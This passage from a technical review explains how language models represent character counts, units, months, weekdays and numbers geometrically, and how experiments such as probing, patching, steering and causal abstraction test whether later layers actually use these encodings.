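Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter. Its answers were consistent with a count that starts at "@@", as the account of the counting heads predicts.

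### Line breaks in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in models they can inspect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The four sizes of GPT-2 predicted only 12 to 20 percent of the line breaks correctly, and a much smaller Pythia model did far better than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more than model size.

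| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

A probe recovers the count about equally well from the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicts nearly twice as many line breaks correctly.

In the stronger models, three directions captured at least 94 percent of the variance among the average activations, and the counts formed a smooth curve. In Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the chosen line width of 150. The period may therefore reflect the range of counts tested as much as a fixed property of the models. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads or test whether the curve affects the output.

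In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added causal evidence for Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the three main directions of its curve sharply increased the error in where it broke lines, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained a small set of additional weights to bring the activations closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6 but barely changed the helix.

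When Todd and colleagues copied the more regular helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training must therefore also have changed something outside these three dimensions, possibly how later layers use the count.

Similar curves might support other kinds of counting. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They measured how much each attention head changes the pattern of distances between values, with 0 meaning no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, and no head in the Gemma models scored above 0.33. The Qwen heads with high scores for indentation kept the levels roughly in order, but those with high scores for number size did not keep the numbers in order.

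These scores can't show whether the heads compare quantities as Haiku's do. A pure rotation preserves every distance and would score 0, and the measure includes no second quantity for the head to align with the first. Bassi and Tomar also tested only how their interventions affected probes, so they didn't establish whether the models' outputs depend on these encodings.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

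The current count and the line width are both in characters, but many everyday comparisons involve different units. The evidence suggests that models use a cruder method for those. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two lengths or masses was larger. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000, and the units were metric, imperial or a mixture.

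The correct answer depends on a sum of two differences:

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units, with logarithms to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The margin is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. All the models answered accurately when the margin was far from zero and did much worse close to it.

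Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. They fitted linear formulas to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The table shows the *R*² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
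|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between numbers and between units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In close comparisons between different metric units, the larger unit always comes with the smaller number, so the two clues in the last row point to opposite answers. The model's preference still closely follows both clues, although neither contains information about how far apart the numbers are. Sasaki and colleagues concluded that the models rely on heuristics about numbers and units rather than converting both quantities to a common scale.

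The comparison between the formulas is uneven, however, because the margin enters as a linear term while the clues in the last row are binary. A straight line would also fit poorly near zero if a model computed the margin and then gave a firm answer either way. But such a model would get close comparisons right, and these models often get them wrong.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations, using a method that learns which directions to swap between inputs so that the output changes as a proposed set of variables predicts. When the variables were the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, the output of Qwen3-4B-Base matched the prediction in 88 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the layer and training run, compared with 50 percent by chance. Swaps based on the two quantities in a common unit also matched more often than chance, but less often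 than swaps based on the differences.

The predictions in this test came from adding the two differences, which is the exact rule. The result therefore supports the view that the model compares numbers and units separately, but it does not show that the model combines them crudely. Sasaki and colleagues note that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. They did not trace it through individual heads and weights, which Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

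Even the crude method compares magnitudes to some extent, because deciding which number is larger depends on their order. If part of the model makes that decision from an ordered encoding, the numbers are variables for that part. The units could be categories, since a model that handles four metric units needs to store only which unit is larger in each of six pairs. The models seem to lack a precise way to compare whole quantities, number and unit together, when they have to answer immediately. When it can reason in text, a related model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, often converts the units explicitly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it rewrote the first length as 45.97 mm and chose the second.

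## Months and weekdays: a circle that the addition does not use

A model can also answer calendar questions by converting months to numbers. To find the month six months after August, it could turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February. Or it could rotate August's point half a turn on a circle of months, without using numbers. Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind and concluded that language models compute with them. A later study traced the addition in one model and found that the model computes 14 as an intermediate step.

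### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse dictionaries, the type of model that Gurnee and colleagues later applied to character counts. A dictionary could represent a whole circle with two vectors, but both would be active at nearly every point, which training penalises. Training therefore tends to produce many vectors spread around the circle, each active over a short stretch. Neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, so grouping the vectors by direction should put all the vectors for a circle in one group.

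For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 vectors into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of them by eye. One group contained the days of the week, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. They also scored each group on how hard it is to split into simpler features, and the weekday group ranked ninth. In Mistral 7B they again found days and months, with the word "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

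They then gave three models every prompt of the form "Two days from Monday is", covering one to seven days from each weekday, and similar prompts covering one to twelve months from each month.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

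GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. The two larger models failed when the same problems were written as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Replacing the starting day

Moving the starting day or month to a new point on the circle, at that word's token, reliably changed the answer only when done in the earlier layers. Around layers 15 to 17, attention heads copy the day to the last token, and changes to the original token in later layers have little effect.

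The result held even without fitting the circle to the arithmetic questions. When Engels and colleagues used the plane from the dictionary at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the questions. The dictionary's plane also worked at layer 6, where the fitted circle from layer 8 had no effect.

They also substituted points that no weekday produces, at 100 angles and various distances from the centre. The weekday with the highest logit depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only that weekday, and both a rotation and a set of day detectors would divide the plane into sectors this way.

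Their test of continuity used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral's 32 layers, the early versions moved towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

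Gupta and colleagues then moved the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model encodes the time of day, but later layers do not read it from the circle's angle.

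Engels and colleagues called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Besides the interventions, they had evidence from the last token, where the model produces its answer. They subtracted everything in Mistral's layer 25 activations that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could explain. What remained formed a clear circle of answer days, which suggested to them that late MLPs might run a Clock or Pizza algorithm. They had not shown how the model gets from the circle they found for the starting day to the one for the answer.

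### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined that step in Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, with durations of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

The model's mistakes are evidence against a rotation, which would treat four months after January and four months after November alike. With January numbered 1, the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, as in three months after June (6 + 3 = 9). Accuracy fell to 68.1 percent when the sum passed 12 and to 30.8 percent when it passed 24. However, questions with larger sums also tend to have longer durations, which may be harder for other reasons.

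To find where the model combines the month and the duration, Feucht and colleagues learned which directions of the last token's activation to swap between questions, a method that Sasaki and colleagues also used for comparisons of length. If the swapped directions hold the starting month, moving them from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should give December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps succeeded in 93 percent of tests for the starting month and 98 percent for the duration. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps worked on the answer instead. Feucht and colleagues found the same transition at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although the two inputs were harder to separate in sums.

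If this MLP rotated the month circle, the answer's position on the circle should appear in its output. Following Engels and colleagues, the researchers fitted probes for circles to the five directions along which activations vary most. At the token for the starting month, they found the circle throughout the network. At the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the MLP had combined the inputs.

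Layer 18 could still have contained a fainter circle outside those five directions. The stronger evidence comes from moving activations between calendar questions and sums.

### Swapping between sums and months

Feucht and colleagues first patched activations from sums into calendar questions, again only in the directions that held the answers. If the model answers through ordinary addition, patching from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, the patch produced the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model answers comparable questions correctly. It succeeded at least 40 percent of the time on each of the three calendar tasks.

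In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. The patched model never named a month. In more than 60 percent of cases, it gave the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114. The researchers suggest that calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the patch does not set that digit.

Questions with the same answer but different sums are especially informative:

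| Question | Sum | Answer | Angle, period 12 | Angle, period 10 | Angle, period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | 3 | March | 90° | 108° | 54° |
| Twelve months after March | 15 | March | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| One month after January | 2 | February | 60° | 72° | 36° |
| Six months after August | 14 | February | 60° | 144° | 252° |

Sums of 3 and 15 fall on the same point of a circle of months, which has a period of 12, so no later layer could distinguish them using that circle. But patching activations from these two cases into an addition prompt gave different numbers. The activation at layer 18 therefore still contains the full sum, before the model takes the remainder.

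The same patch shows that in many of the model's errors, it adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month. For example, the model gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, which is June. Feucht and colleagues patched activations from wrongly answered month questions like this one into sums, and in 63 percent of these interventions the model produced the month question's correct sum, here 30 (10 + 20).

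Weekdays fit the account less neatly, perhaps because they have no standard numbering. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In a separate experiment, treating Saturday as 0 worked best, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. The two numberings are compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and 10 and 0 are at the same point on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

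### The sum has circles of its own

The model adds on circles other than the month circle. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and could reliably read sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at the last token. These are largely the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark had found in number helices. When Feucht and colleagues applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

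The researchers then used these probes to write in a different sum. For example, four months after March is July, with a sum of 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over all questions, the answer matching the new sum became the most likely one, but only after they made the circles ten times their normal size. Activations this far outside the normal range give weaker evidence than swaps between real questions. Almost every attempt failed on "three months after January", while most worked on "seven months after January".

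The weights show more specifically that 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, or 0.2 percent of its total, write mainly to the directions that hold the answers to sums. The researchers removed these neurons in one test, and in another removed all the MLP neurons in the layer except these. The calendar results below are for durations of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Random guessing |
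|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The model uses these neurons for both sums and calendar questions. But without them, it still answers a third to a half of the calendar questions, so it must have some other way of getting part of the answer.

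The neurons form groups, one for each period. A neuron whose activity repeats every ten numbers also writes to the circle with period 10. One such neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. Two neurons' activity depends on whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, the model put more probability on the months just before and after the correct one.

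Some of these neurons look like entries in a look-up table. Each neuron in this model multiplies two values. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons get one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the duration. For example, one neuron with period 5 multiplies a value that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by one that is high when the duration is one more than a multiple of 5.

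A full table for period 5 would need 25 such entries, one for each pair of remainders, but the group has only six neurons. For each pair, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the correct angle. The trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm need only four products of sines and cosines, so six neurons that multiply could do the calculation. The researchers did not fit that formula to the neurons. Still, with so few neurons, a rule that covers all pairs is more likely than a stored answer for each.

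Under the use criterion, the number circles therefore plausibly encode a variable for this group of neurons. The month circle does not encode a variable for them, because they add 8 and 6 rather than positions in the year. Other components must convert August into 8, and 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts 14 into February. A category read-out that stores one month for each sum would be enough. It could also explain why the model struggles with large sums, if it has learned the entries for those sums poorly.

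### The token and layer behind each result

The measurements in the two studies are compatible because they come from different points in the calculation.

| Experiment | Token | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, replacing the point on the circle | Starting day or month | Up to about 15–17 | The answer changes to match |
| Feucht and colleagues, swapping inputs and sums | Last | 18 | The model adds in base 10 |
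| Feucht and colleagues, probing for the answer's circle | Last | From 22–25 | A circle of days or months appears |
| Engels and colleagues, subtracting the effects of the inputs | Last | 25 | The answer days form a circle |

Suppose a researcher replaces August with September on the circle at an early layer. If the model adds by moving around the circle, its answer to "six months after" changes from February to March. If it converts months to numbers, it adds 6 to 9 instead of to 8 and gets 15, which is also March. The early intervention therefore doesn't show that the network adds months by moving around the circle, which is what the phrase "unit of computation" suggests.

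The appendix to Engels and colleagues' paper contains a hint that Llama 3 8B does the addition in base 10. They broke down the model's activations at the last token into simple patterns. From layer 18 on, one of these patterns depended on whether the answer was an odd- or even-numbered month. A circle with period 2 for the sum would produce this pattern, since subtracting 12 does not change whether a number is odd.

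They also found a weak circle for the answer month as early as layer 18, which seems to conflict with the later probes. But the sums in their questions cover only 23 consecutive values, and waves with periods 10 and 12 are similar over such a short range. The apparent month circle at that layer may have been partly the model's last-digit circle.

The two studies also used different models. Engels and colleagues worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forward, and a model might handle "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" differently.

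### Circles from word statistics

If the addition doesn't use the circle of months, the circle most likely comes from the text that the model learns from. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on a task that involves no calendar arithmetic. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network had to compress this list, for example into 1,000 numbers, and then reconstruct it.

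The months formed a circle in these networks. In the texts, January appears with February and December more often than with August, and a network short of space can use such patterns. "Christmas" lay near December on the circle, so "December" in a text helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a text mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled, so the network didn't wrongly add "Christmas". When the researchers gave the network more space, the months moved towards unrelated directions and the circle disappeared.

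Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They started from word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the number of months between them. In a table of these values for all pairs of months, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always waves, and the embeddings of the months are built from them:

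(√λ₁ cos(2π*m*/12), √λ₁ sin(2π*m*/12), √λ₂ cos(4π*m*/12), √λ₂ sin(4π*m*/12), …),

where *m* is the number of the month and each λ is the strength of a wave in the table. When the values fall steadily with distance, the wave that goes round once a year is the strongest, and its cosine and sine form a circle.

An example with the four seasons and invented values shows why. Suppose that each season has a value of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

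1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5

0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2

0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5

0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1.

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) returns the same pattern times 0.8, and so does multiplying it by (0, 1, 0, −1). The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is scaled by only 0.2. The only other pattern has the same value for every season, so it doesn't separate them. If we use the two patterns scaled by 0.8 as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

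Karkada and colleagues found that their formulas closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The circle survived in embeddings of moderate size even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two different months, a change that should have destroyed it. They explain this by pointing out that many other words also depend on the time of year. January and February resemble each other because both appear with the same seasonal words, even if they never appear together.

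*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from cycles to other kinds of symmetry and derives the musical circle of fifths from the statistics of chords. None of these explanations requires the network to add, which fits the finding that GPT-2 has clear circles but answers at chance level.

### Strong waves, unreadable digits

Word statistics can also produce periodic patterns in numbers that are less useful than they look. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 rise and fall with each period as the numbers increase, a quantity known as *Fourier power*. Every language model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because round numbers are common.

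They then trained several networks of up to about 320 million weights on the same text, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained linear probes to recover each number's remainder from its embedding and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, the transformer's probe scored 85. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes were at chance for every divisor tested.

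A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. If the embeddings have no Fourier power at a period, a linear probe cannot recover the remainder for that period better than chance. But however much power there is, the probe's accuracy can still be arbitrarily close to chance.

The proof uses an embedding with only one coordinate. For the last digit, it is

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (last digit of *n*) + *B* × (number of complete tens in *n*).

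When *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, all the numbers that end in 3 lie between 3.000 and 3.099, and those that end in 4 lie between 4.000 and 4.099. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly. If *B* is changed to 10, 13 lands at 13 and 993 at 993, so the embedding is the ordinary number line, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along it.

A linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Within an interval, every run of ten consecutive numbers contains each digit once, so only one number in ten matches the assigned digit. The nine cuts can add at most one correct answer each, so the classifier can get at most 109 of 1,000 numbers right, or 10.9 percent.

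The Fourier power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the distances between the averages for the ten digits, and changing *B* moves all ten averages by the same amount. But numbers with the same last digit are very close together in the first case and spread over nearly the whole line in the second.

The ordinary number line has no visible peak at period 10 because other periods also have a lot of power. But Fu and colleagues give an example, with *A* = 5 and *B* = 31, that has a clear peak and is still almost as hard to classify as their theorem allows. The LSTM had a similar problem in many dimensions, where large differences among numbers with the same last digit hid the differences between digits. Adding connections that let information bypass a layer, as the residual stream does in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score for the last digit to 39.

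A Fourier peak is therefore weak evidence that a network encodes digits in a readable form, and even weaker evidence that later layers use that encoding to add. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes and then intervening on what the probes detected. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays can also have strong Fourier peaks without readable categories.

They also tested what makes the digits readable. In one experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is overall. The peaks stayed the same, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Swapping whole sequences of numbers between texts reduced the transformer's score for the last digit from 85 to 29, which means that much of the information must come from the words around a number.

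Training on arithmetic can produce readable digits too. Networks that learned only to add numbers of up to nine digits developed nearly perfect codes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. They received long numbers in blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000. When every number fitted into one block, the networks didn't have to compute remainders, and probes for them stayed near chance. When the numbers were written in base 15, the probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, so which remainders were readable depended on the base.

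Fu and colleagues trained the transformers further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers. The transformer that had learned from ordinary text improved much faster than the one that had learned from randomised numbers, although both had started with the same peaks.

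## Experiments that test how an encoding is used

Swaps between real values can't distinguish a reader that calculates from one that looks up stored answers. More informative experiments set the encoding to a state that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce, such as a point between two values or half its usual strength. The two kinds of reader may then behave differently, although each experiment can also give the expected result for the wrong reason.

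### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from those for one day of the week to those for another. Their prompts asked, for example, which day is four days after Monday. They averaged the last-token activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting points, one per day. They fitted another curve to the probabilities the model outputs for the seven days.

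Before intervening, they compared distances along the two curves and found a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlation fell to 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

Wurgaft and colleagues then took 50 points along a path, wrote them into the model one at a time, and recorded the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle, words other than days sometimes had more combined probability than any single day. Averaged over four tasks, steering along the straight line moved the outputs 2.8 times as far from the output curve as steering along the curve did. Some of this difference may come from the procedure, because they changed only 64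 directions of the activation on the curve but replaced the whole activation on the straight line.

A reader that operates on a value should respond smoothly to movement along the curve, but a reader that only recognises categories can too. For example, suppose each day of the week had its own axis at right angles to the other six, so that all days were equally far apart. Suppose also that the output layer multiplied each coordinate by 10 and applied a softmax to get probabilities.

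| Position of the activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's point | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Halfway from Monday to Tuesday | 49% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuesday's point | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Halfway from Monday straight to Thursday | 49% | 0% | 0% | 49% |

A path that visits Tuesday and Wednesday gives a smooth, ordered transition, and the direct path gives a jump. This read-out makes no use of calendar order, so the order comes from the path. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve also passes exactly through the average point for every day. The distances would also match in this example, because every step from one day to the next has the same length in the activations and in the outputs.

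Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of the weekdays and months from the activations, so that order is a fact about the model, but later layers don't necessarily calculate with it. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves.

The choice of layer also limits the result. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, steered three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on month questions. Changing the starting month or the number of months, each at its own token, worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the last third. Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, therefore tests how the model turns an answer it has already computed into a word. They chose a late layer so that the geometry would be complete, and they leave steering intermediate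 quantities to future work.

Another of their experiments is more informative because its output is continuous. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. When they moved the network's activation along the fitted curve of positions, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly uphill. When they moved it along a straight path instead, the car blurred and then jumped. If the downstream part of the network used only a few broad position categories, the car would have jumped along the curve too, though many narrow, overlapping detectors could also produce smooth motion.

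For calendar questions, a better test would intervene before the calculation and record what the layer that reads the encoding writes to the residual stream, rather than the final probabilities. A 10° shift in the input should carry over to the output if the layer rotates the circle, but not if it detects categories.

### Varying the strength

An experimenter can also fade out an encoding gradually. If the reader uses a value, we might expect the output to change in proportion. If the reader detects a category, the output should stay the same up to a threshold and then switch.

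In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse dictionary of 512 features on the activations of a network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. Most of the features were active in bands along one axis of space, so each marked a region or a set of regions. A coordinate that grew steadily along the axis would have needed only one feature.

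Miao and colleagues then removed features gradually from 53,000 objects, in steps of 5 percent, and measured the error in the reconstruction. Across 848,000 feature removals, the error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The rapid rise was sharper for features with larger total effects, and for those with the largest effects it came about halfway through the removal. They concluded that the network's features approximate discrete states.

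The S-shaped curve is weak evidence for this, because a part that slides steadily can produce one too. Take a part with soft, bell-shaped edges that moves a distance of four standard deviations as its feature fades. The squared error after a fraction *t* of the removal is proportional to

1 − e^(−4*t*²).

The error reaches 4 percent of its final value when a tenth of the feature is gone, 23 percent at a quarter, 64 percent at half and 91 percent at three quarters. It levels off because the part no longer overlaps its old position, so moving it further adds little error. Miao and colleagues' pictures are better evidence. When the researchers removed a feature for one end of an object, parts vanished there and appeared elsewhere without passing through the space between.

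Fading a feature also changes its strength, which may not be the value it encodes. For example, if a number is encoded as an angle on a circle, shrinking the circle doesn't change the angle. A downstream component that compares angles would keep giving the same output until the circle became too small relative to other signals, and the change in output would then look like a threshold. The dose should therefore be a change in the encoded value.

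*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports such an experiment on MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images, a written instruction and joint positions. The wrist can turn from −172.8° to 172.8°, and the activations for these angles lie on an open arc. The researchers trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle and back so they could shift the encoded angle by 20° or 40° in either direction.

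The robot turned its wrist in the direction opposite to the edit. A single edit produced about a third of a degree of rotation for every degree of the edit. Repeating the edit at every step turned the wrist back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit. This is expected if the network subtracts its estimate of the wrist's angle from its target angle. An estimate 20° too high should then make it turn the wrist back by about 20°.

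The researchers built the edit from the activations alone and did not train it to produce any particular movement, so the response is strong evidence that the network uses the angle as a quantity. The network could still store a separate correction for each range of angles. Edits in steps of one or two degrees would test this, because stored corrections would make the response rise in jumps rather than smoothly.

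### Removing part of the code

Removing part of an encoding can show how its values depend on one another. If a network had separate detectors for distances of 0–5 cm, 5–10 cm and so on, removing one detector would damage only the encoding of distances in its range. If the network read every distance from the same direction, removing that direction would damage the encoding of all of them.

MolmoBot's encoding of the distance between its gripper and its target fits neither description. The researchers trained one linear probe for distances under 15 cm (near) and another for 15 to 70 cm (far), then erased the directions each probe used, one set at a time. Erasing 32 far directions reduced the far probe's *R*² from 0.84 to nearly zero, but the near probe still had an *R*² of 0.71. Erasing the near directions reversed the pattern.

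The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.04). In artificial activations that encoded distance along a single direction, similar probes had a cosine above 0.9, so splitting the range doesn't explain the separation. Distance is still graded within each range, and the intact probes had errors of about 1.3 cm near the target and 3.6 cm farther away. The researchers describe the two codes as a fine ruler for grasping and a coarse one for the approach.

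But these results show what a probe can recover, and probes are not part of the robot's control system. To test whether the control system uses the encoding, an experimenter could erase the far directions during a movement and check whether the arm still approached the object, then erase the near directions and check whether it still grasped the object.

If removing a feature changed a model's behaviour only for a narrow range of values, that wouldn't prove that later parts of the network treat those values as categories. The ten dictionary features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku each cover a limited range, so removing one should mainly affect counts in that range. Yet the attention heads that read these counts compare them with the line width as quantities.

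### Matching a network to a program

Tests of causal abstraction make the same swap between inputs in both a network and a program that might explain it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this swap an *interchange intervention* in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

Suppose the program adds two-digit numbers by carrying. For 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add to 11, so the carry is 1. For 18 + 11 = 29, the carry is 0. If the program runs on 27 + 64 but takes its carry from 18 + 11, it returns 81. If part of the network's activation holds the carry, replacing only that part with its value from 18 + 11 should also change the network's answer from 91 to 81. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the program.

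The relevant part is often spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* therefore looks for directions in activation space. It computes

*h*_new = *h*_base + **P**(*h*_source − *h*_base),

where *h*_base is the activation for 27 + 64, *h*_source is the one for 18 + 11, and **P** keeps only the component along the chosen directions. Training adjusts these directions, but not the network itself, until the network's answers match the program's as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

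This method can show which quantity a network holds at some point, such as a sum of 14 rather than the month February. It shows less about how later parts of the network use that quantity. As Geiger and colleagues note, interchange interventions use only values that actual inputs produce, so if a network matches a program that uses a rotation, it will match one that uses a look-up table equally well.

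### Alignments that fit too much

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any program that solves it, even if the two work quite differently.

The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. It also requires a countable set of inputs and enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the program's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible alignment function can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the program's answer, and write in an activation that produces it, so that the function, rather than the network, carries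 out the program.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such functions can also be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed program has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible alignment, interchange-intervention accuracy was close to 100 percent in language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and high in two small trained models that never learned it. With rotations, accuracy was close to perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

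One reply is to allow only linear alignments, which the theorem doesn't cover. These can still handle circles, since a circle lies in a plane and two directions are enough to swap it. But linear alignments can also be too flexible. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on a task that required reproducing a quantity. One candidate program keeps a single count and tracks the current phase of the task, while another keeps separate counts for the demonstration and the response. In one version of the task, a flexible linear alignment matched both programs with more than 95 percent accuracy in the same type of network.

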